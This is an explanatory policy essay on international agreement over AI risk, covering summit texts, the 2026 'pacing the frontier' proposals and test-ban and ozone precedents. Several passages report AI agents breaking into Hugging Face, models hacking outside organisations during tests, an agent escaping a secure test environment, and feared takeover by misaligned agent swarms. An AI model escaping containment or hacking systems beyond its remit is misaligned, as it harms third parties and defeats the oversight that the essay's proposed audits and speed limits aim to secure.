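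The Singapore group was larger and included people from competing companies, but it agreed on less. The Dialogues are smaller, and most participants were already worried about catastrophe, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what scientists in general think. But it is better evidence that nationality doesn't have to prevent agreement, because the participants come from the two countries whose rivalry governments cite as a reason for developing AI faster.

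### Did governments listen?

The clearest sign of the scientists' influence is the Seoul ministers' statement. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the ministers warned about help with weapons, deception and systems that replicate without human approval, all of which were among the scientists' red lines. But developers and outside testers had been looking for the same behaviour since 2023, so the ministers could have taken the ideas from them instead. The ministers' statement was also softer than the red lines, which were limits that the scientists wanted no system to cross. The ministers described capabilities that could pose severe risks and planned to discuss thresholds.

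The red lines were drafted in China, but the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement, and the United States later refused to sign the Paris one. The two governments did not agree to a joint text on safety at either summit, although scientists from both countries had already done so.

In Seoul, leaders said they would use assessments such as the International AI Safety Report to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate. Scientists delivered the report's first full edition in time for the Paris summit, but the signatories there left it out of their statement. If a lack of shared evidence had been the main obstacle to agreement, the report should have brought governments closer together.

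Scientists have had more success getting governments to create institutions that study AI than to adopt rules that restrict it. Governments paid for the report, opened safety institutes and linked them in a network. These steps were useful and required no agreement on timelines, and they left each government free to decide what to do about the findings.

### How far each text went

The table shows the highest of the five levels of agreement that each text reached. A text reaches the second level only if the parties name a priority and are willing to give something up for it.

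| Text | Highest level | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1: a problem exists | Each government kept its own policy, although some paid for new institutes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 3: a measure | Cooperation between institutes, with no power over developers |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 3: a measure | Planned shared thresholds but set none |
| Seoul company commitments | 3: a measure | Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce them |
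| Paris statement | 1: a problem exists | Broad priorities, with almost nothing about frontier risks |
| New Delhi Declaration | 1: a problem exists | Voluntary principles |
| International AI Safety Report | 1: a problem exists | Recommends no policies, by design |
| Singapore Consensus | 2: a priority, for research only | Leaves policy to others |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | 3: a measure | The participants cannot bind their governments |

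The Seoul ministers came closest to the fourth level, which requires agreed numbers, and technical disagreement probably made that level harder to reach. They acknowledged that they needed more data about some of the risks, and a government cannot easily set a limit on deception if testers have no reliable way to measure it. But the signatories in Paris could have reported on the work's progress or set a new deadline without agreeing on any numbers, and they did neither.

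## Did the warnings of 2026 produce a common position on slowing down?

Ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose shared thresholds for severe risk, but the governments that met in Paris dropped the plan. In 2026 the pressure for limits came from people who build frontier models. By December many of them had endorsed "pacing the frontier", but they had not agreed how much slower to go, who would check or what to do about China.

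### What the July letter asked for

The phrase became the title of an open letter that 1,134 employees of AI companies published on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that a day later the letter had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

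The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Their only request, which Mowshowitz reproduces, was that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow development if that becomes necessary.

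Building a way to slow AI development requires far less sacrifice than slowing it, so the break-even rule predicts that people with very different timelines can support building one. The signatories could also agree so widely because they did not have to say when to slow down, by how much or who would decide. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A rule of that kind must specify a level, a jurisdiction and a date, and the letter specified none of them.

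Security incidents made more people willing to consider a slowdown. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that month, and by late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences.

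In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the AI companies to coordinate. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they said that joint efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Later that month, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress would still seem fast. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions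 of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that others can verify what it promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take the problem of verifying compliance seriously.

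Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for them. He also described four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that at the same time he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and prevent the theft of American models.

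Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful AI. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

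This argument depends on how useful the extra time would be, which cannot be inferred from a forecast of when AGI will arrive. An opponent could also use the argument against Amodei, since next year's models should be more informative to study than this year's. Amodei could reply that those models may be too dangerous to study.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree

Within 48 hours the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside OpenAI, and he promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk qualified his endorsement, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

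Musk and Amodei endorsed the same phrase without agreeing on whether research itself should slow down. Musk's version leaves out much of what Amodei wanted. Holding back a release can stop criminals from using a model, but it doesn't stop the company from using AI to speed up its own research, and it may make that research harder for outsiders to notice.

People also questioned Amodei's motives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised $81 billion on 19 November and was the largest on record. A slowdown might also preserve the lead of Anthropic and OpenAI, which Alberto thinks dominate the frontier. But that motive would not explain why Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei, because Alberto expects the companies they run to struggle to catch up.

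### Objections from Trump, Meta, Nvidia and China

President Trump gave several reasons for rejecting a slowdown. He appealed to competition, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins." He denied that there is a safety problem, calling fear of AI a "hoax". He also questioned the honesty of the industry's leaders, asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He did not claim in these remarks that powerful AI is far away. His argument about competition makes most sense if AI will soon be extremely powerful, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of AI is a hoax.

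*Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers Trump's question with the economist George Stigler's theory that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit. A rule that costs every company money may still help the largest, because they can afford lawyers that new entrants can't. Another possible answer is that each company would accept a limit if its rivals had to as well.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also opposed a general slowdown. Both later signed an audit accord at the White House, so they evidently objected more to a slower pace than to outside checks. Both had competitive reasons to object. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, and a company trying to catch up, as Alberto's account suggests Meta was, has more to lose from a limit on speed. These reasons don't prove their motives, and since both men accepted audits, they may have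 seen some danger.

The hostile reaction in China was about competition and trust. Alberto reports that Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei had given the newspaper grounds for suspicion by asking China to cooperate while asking Washington to restrict China's supply of chips. He would say that the restrictions allow American companies to slow down without losing their lead, but Chinese officials could see the plan as a request to accept second place.

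*Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the essay with a model of a two-player race by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four outcomes: both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. The article puts Amodei's plan in the fourth category. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would hurt it more, but cutting its supply of chips does not make it stop. This is a good argument for sharing evidence about accidents with China, but a weaker one against export controls, which could slow the laggard down even if they don't persuade it to stop.

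### Is the problem competition or trust?

Axios described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the others do. Whether that is true affects which measures could help, as an invented example shows. Two companies can each slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets *r*. A company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q* expects 3*q* from slowing down and *rq* + (1 − *q*) from racing. When *r* is below 3, it should slow down if

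*q* > 1/(4 − *r*).

Suppose *r* is 2, because racing alone brings profits but might end in disaster for everyone. The company should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Its difficulty is trusting its rival, and evaluators can help by showing each company what the other is doing.

If *r* is 4, the company should race even when it is certain that its rival will slow down, so better information won't help. A law can help by setting a penalty for racing. If the penalty is 2, racing alone brings only 2 and racing together brings −1, so slowing down is better whatever the rival does.

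How dangerous people think AI is therefore affects the kind of agreement they need. Someone who expects a race to end badly even for the winner has a low *r* and mainly wants assurance that the others will slow down too. Someone who agrees with Trump that there is no second place has a high *r* and will probably slow down only if forced to. Congress could impose a penalty on American companies, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China.

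### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump now prefers "super intelligence" to "AI"). The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

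IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards.

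None of these duties limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord prescribes no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could both comply even if one hired a much stricter auditor. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

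Amodei and Trump could both sign the accord because it left out the slowdown they disagreed on. On the day of the ceremony, Trump still said there would be a winner and a loser, while Amodei saw the accord as support for steps similar to his own first one. The accord is an incompletely theorized agreement in Sunstein's sense, but it still extended the principle of outside auditing to companies whose leaders opposed a slowdown. It reached the third of the five levels of agreement, a shared measure, but did not include numbers or enforcement.

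Some of the promised checks have since begun. By the end of November, Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had arranged for four outside organisations to assess its systems. But both companies had already promised embedded evaluators, Anthropic in Amodei's September essay and OpenAI in response to it, so the accord may have added little. The accord also did not visibly slow releases. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases did not breach the accord's terms.

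### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI. Its most concrete product was a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November, but it is unclear whether they did.

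A hotline could be useful without any agreement on timelines. If a developer's agents escaped from a test in one country and attacked computers in another, a quick call might stop officials from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But it does not restrict what either country may train, and either government can choose not to answer. A hotline falls short of even the lowest of Amodei's four levels, a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons.

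The higher levels would need a way to detect cheating. Amodei compared a speed limit on AI that improves itself with SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. The article also recalls the test-ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Negotiators on AI could also begin with whatever they can observe. For now they cannot observe the rate of self-improvement, which worries Amodei most, and this would be a problem even for two governments that agreed on every forecast.

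### Christiano's case for pausing now

More than 20 researchers published a paper on an intelligence explosion in September, and METR published its findings on Anthropic's faster progress on 5 November. Eleven days later, Paul Christiano called for a pause in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and formerly led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

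Christiano thought there was roughly a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover during that year at closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without serious precautions.

He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. If a company builds a very powerful system, sees it behaving badly and holds it back, poor security may let someone steal the system or the method for building it. The company could then no longer slow AI development by stopping its own work. Good security has to be in place before the dangerous system exists, because there may be no time to add it afterwards.

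Amodei and Christiano both expect very powerful AI soon and both worry about China, but they disagree about a pause. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build the technology first. Christiano argues that if the companies continue without better security, China could steal what they build. Their disagreement depends partly on whether a Chinese spy agency could break into an American AI company, and on how far behind Chinese developers would be if it could not. Experts can investigate both questions without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

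Christiano's condition would be hard to apply. Protecting a company against a determined government is difficult, so the pause could last for years. Outsiders would also find it harder to confirm a halt to research on better algorithms than a halt to a large training run. Security would not make the systems safe either, and Christiano thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Others who take an intelligence explosion seriously prefer to wait, including Erdil, who thinks too few people yet understand what is at stake.

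### Amodei's waiting period

Two weeks after Christiano's interview, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and general pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, the most specific element, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. According to *Skynet With A Press Office*, Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work.

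A short delay after each new model could matter. Suppose a company takes eight months to build its first model, and each model lets it build the next in half the time. The first four models take 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 months, and after that the steps quickly become too short for people to follow. If the company has to wait three months after each model, the same four steps take 27 months. Each step then takes at least three months, however good the models become, so the company can complete at most about four a year. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be about 26 a year.

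In this example, nobody works on the next model during the wait. In reality, people and older models could continue that work, so the rule would slow a company down less than it does in the example. Someone would also have to define when a model "advances the frontier", and a company could try to divide a large improvement into small ones that did not qualify.

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading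 American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic gave up something it values by postponing a training run on its own, which makes its support for pacing more credible than a signature would. The delay also partly meets Christiano's concern, since Anthropic is using the time to secure the model's weights. But he asked for researchers to stop working on better algorithms, and postponing one training run doesn't require that. The other companies also haven't had to follow Anthropic.

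Critics disagree about what is wrong with Amodei's law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules. Both objections are about who can be trusted with power, and he could hold them whether superintelligence was one year away or thirty.

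Mowshowitz makes almost the opposite complaint in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports the required risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write a rule for them that an unwilling company could not evade. He also reports that companies are not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets. And he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country took part. The answer would show whether Amodei objects mainly because of competition with China, or because he thinks either that developers can make AI safe without stopping or that its benefits are too great to postpone.

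Anthropic's own lobbying had already made some people doubt it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and, in the view of one critic, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The draft and the essay differ considerably on who may regulate AI, not on how dangerous it is.

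### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and allow those limits to rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

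They suggest measuring progress with *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

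A threshold set as a single number would be easier to compare across companies than one set by a vague phrase like "more powerful". But the companies would have to use the same text, and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, while much of the danger comes from what models do. Reinforcement learning can make an agent better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next word. And a perplexity score does not measure how far a model's abilities exceed people's, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. The company accepts some of these limits, since it would use perplexity alongside other tests and make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

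Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to one that did not. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description fits the limit, which has no number and can rise, but it fits the requirement for safeguards less well, because that requirement could stop a company if somebody else judged whether it had met the standard. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

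OpenAI's main argument for common rules is that companies should not fall behind for being careful. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a secure test environment, and it says the pause came at a "real competitive cost". It had to decide without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

### Where agreement stops

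| Proposal | What would trigger restraint | How long it would last | Who or what would verify it | Treatment of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Not stated | Not stated | Tools that governments and companies have yet to develop | An international effort |
| Amodei, September | AI's growing role in AI research, and misaligned agents | Perhaps an extra year or two | Embedded evaluators | Coordinate among democracies, restrict China's chips and seek a deal with it |
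| White House accord | None, because it does not limit pace | Ongoing audits | An outside auditor for each company | Voluntary rules for six companies |
| Christiano | The current danger and poor security | Until companies can protect weights and secrets | Some test of their security | Stop China from stealing the technology |
| Amodei's speed limit | A new model that advances the frontier | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Embedded evaluators and a public agency | A law for American developers and export controls on China |
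| OpenAI | Reaching a capability threshold | Until the developer demonstrates adequate safeguards | Perplexity and other tests, with no named inspector | The same standards for every frontier developer |

The conditions for restarting differ more than the table suggests. Amodei's speed limit lets a company go ahead when the waiting period ends unless an agency intervenes, while OpenAI's second principle requires the company to show first that its safeguards work. When tests are inconclusive, which evaluators say is common, the company would tend to proceed under Amodei's rule and wait under OpenAI's. OpenAI's rule could therefore be much stricter, but only if someone other than the company judges the evidence.

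There is wider agreement on the narrower question of whether AI should build its successor without human involvement. Amodei says it would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company to allow this, and OpenAI and Narayanan also want limits on it. They share this priority with Amodei even though their expectations about AI are very different from his.

Amodei believes current AI cannot yet build its successor unaided. If he is right, a company that promises not to let it do so gives up nothing today. Keeping the promise will require a real sacrifice once a developer has a system that could do the job and suspects that a competitor is about to let its own system try.

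## How have other fields agreed before the science was settled?

Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to the missile caps of the Cold War, and governments have often bargained over other dangers before their scientists could measure them. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most kinds of nuclear test while experts still disagreed about how to detect the rest. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer before anyone had proved the link. Governments have found it much harder to act on climate change, even though scientists came to agree on the basic danger.

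### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Fallout prompted the campaign for a test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Three years later the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to keep its radioactive products in the ground. Its yield was equal to 1.7 kilotons of TNT.

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats discussed a treaty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Khrushchev gave way, and scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July 1958. They soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the sea. For a deep underground test, they could rely only on seismic waves.

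*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how seismologists located seismic events and tried to tell explosions from earthquakes. The fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists can work out where it started from the times it reaches different stations. To identify the cause, they looked at which way the ground moved first. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first rise at every station, whereas in an earthquake it first falls at some of them. But background noise often hides the first movement of a weak signal, and about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from the Rainier nuclear test.

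The experts recommended a network based on a British proposal for 160 to 170 land stations. They expected it to identify 90% of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the unidentified events, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. The experts based all of this on data from one underground explosion.

### One set of data, two conclusions

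New American tests in October 1958 provided more data, but the two sides disagreed even more. When their scientists met again in late 1959, they argued about how an explosion's magnitude *M* depends on its yield *Y* in kilotons. Barth gives both formulas:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas agree for an explosion of about 45 kilotons, but for one kiloton the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The difference matters because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets put the number at 3,000.

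Part of the gap came from which stations each side counted. The Soviets left out those between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where the Earth's structure weakens the signal, while the Americans included them. A seismologist's 1981 formula for the Nevada test site gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, about halfway between the Soviet and American figures, although the delegations had also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use.

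Barth found no evidence that either government told its scientists what to conclude. The American physicist Hans Bethe supported a test ban, yet helped present a theory that exploding a bomb in a huge cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, which made a ban look harder to police. Even so, every scientist's position on the data matched his nationality. The Americans mainly feared missing a secret test, and the Soviets mainly feared losing a treaty, so each group was strict about a different kind of error.

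### How many inspections?

The argument about earthquakes became one about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders said the West would use the visits to spy. The table lists the main offers, as reported by Richards and Zavales, except for the American figure of seven, which comes from The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
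|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 a year | No quota |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 proposed before | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | None, if the treaty left out underground tests | None |

The Americans had originally arrived at 20 inspections by a rule that inspecting 30% of unidentified events would deter cheating. By 1962, better records suggested that only 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Under the old rule, that would require three to five inspections, close to what Khrushchev offered. The Americans could answer that they now wanted to ban smaller explosions too, which would leave more events to check.

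Seismology could estimate the chance of catching a cheat, but it could not determine the right number of inspections, because the chance needed to deter cheating depends on how much a government would gain by it. In January 1963 a Soviet negotiator argued that the American inspection quota had never had any foundation, since Washington had just cut it in half (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*). Kennedy's own officials disagreed about the number (Office of the Historian, *Summary of Print Volume VII*).

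### What the 1963 treaty left out

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The American and British negotiators then said they would accept a ban that covered only tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea, and the three governments finished the text in ten days. Each side could watch for those tests from outside the other's territory. The partial ban was robust in the sense used in robust decision-making, because it would work whether the optimistic or the pessimistic seismologists were right.

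Political interests also helped. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, suspected that Khrushchev's main aim was to isolate China, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of weapons. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. The American military chiefs had supported the treaty on condition that the country kept up an extensive underground testing programme. Goodby points out that the exemption for underground tests also weakened the treaty as a barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, because other countries could use such tests to develop them.

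The technical obstacle was much smaller than governments had believed. In 1959 an American seismologist told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. Later work put the number at about zero. Researchers had found that when an explosion and an earthquake produce equally strong deep waves, the explosion's surface waves are much weaker. At the Nevada site the average difference was more than sixfold. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963.

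But apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s, governments did not start negotiating a full ban on nuclear testing until 1994. The United States signed the resulting treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. If doubts about detection had been the only obstacle, better detection should have brought a ban sooner. But both superpowers also wanted to keep testing, and the 1963 treaty had largely removed the fallout that first turned people against testing.

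### Cutting CFCs before the proof

In the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed on a limited first step and a way to change it as they learned more. The treaty concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that shields people from cancer-causing ultraviolet light.

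Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) how little of the science anyone had confirmed when governments signed the protocol in September 1987. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. British scientists had reported in 1985 that spring ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, but the models had not predicted this "ozone hole", and most scientists thought it an anomaly that might have natural causes.

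Negotiators at least had a shared description of what was known, a joint assessment of the evidence by about 150 scientists from several countries. Governments could therefore argue about what to do without each bringing its own data, unlike the seismologists' governments, which had brought rival readings.

UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required industrial countries to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone loss was a "rich man's problem", and developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out.

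The treaty required members to review these limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of all consumption could change the cuts, and the change would bind even those who voted against it. Stopping the 50% cut required a larger coalition, with two thirds of the votes and two thirds of consumption, so the cut would go ahead if countries disagreed about new evidence.

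Two weeks after the treaty was signed, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone yet. In March 1988 an international panel found that ozone had already declined over North America, Europe and much of Asia, and that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the loss. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, according to the Church Times. They also extended the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

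### Was it the science or the price?

Benedick calls science the "indispensable element" in this success, but others give more credit to money. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2008) emphasises how the United States judged its own costs and benefits. He argues that limiting CFCs was worthwhile for some countries, including the United States, even if they acted alone. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points to substitutes, which made the cuts cheap enough for rich countries to help poor ones avoid building CFC industries.

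The behaviour of companies supports the economic explanation, because American and European companies had access to the same science but responded differently. A coalition of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, before the formal talks began. European producers resisted, and Benedick's team came across an official European negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company.

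But many of the substitutes did not exist when governments signed the treaty. Benedick says the first targets were beyond the best technology available, and that the treaty made research into alternatives profitable by guaranteeing that the CFC market would shrink. AT&T, for example, helped develop a citrus-based replacement for a CFC used to clean circuit boards. As a negotiator, Benedick had reason to credit the treaty, but such cases suggest that regulation can lead to substitutes as well as depend on them. National interest seems the better explanation for the first cuts, which governments made on thin evidence. The total phase-out needed both the findings of 1988 and the falling cost of alternatives.

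### Why agreement on climate science was not enough

In 1987 Benedick recommended that the United States propose a similar scientific body for climate change, and the IPCC began work the next year. By 2001, Benedick wrote, nobody disputed that an indefinite build-up of greenhouse gases could be calamitous, though scientists were still unsure when and where the harm would occur and how severe it would be. Yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 led to only modest steps, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*.

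Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States was an early supporter of limits on ozone-depleting chemicals but generally opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did roughly the reverse. Differences in what each treaty would cost the two countries might explain this pattern, since Britain was home to a major CFC producer, but a general difference in respect for science cannot.

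It also matters who bears the costs. Suppose closing a factory would cost its owner 10 and save other people 30. If those people are rich, they can pay the owner 15 to close it, and everyone gains. If they are poor, the factory may stay open even if everyone accepts the figures. Legal Planet argues that the ozone treaty resembled the first case and that climate change resembles the second, because its likely victims are relatively poor. The legal scholar Daniel Magraw objects that Sunstein's comparison plays down other differences between the two problems and relies on cost-benefit analysis, which Magraw considers unreliable.

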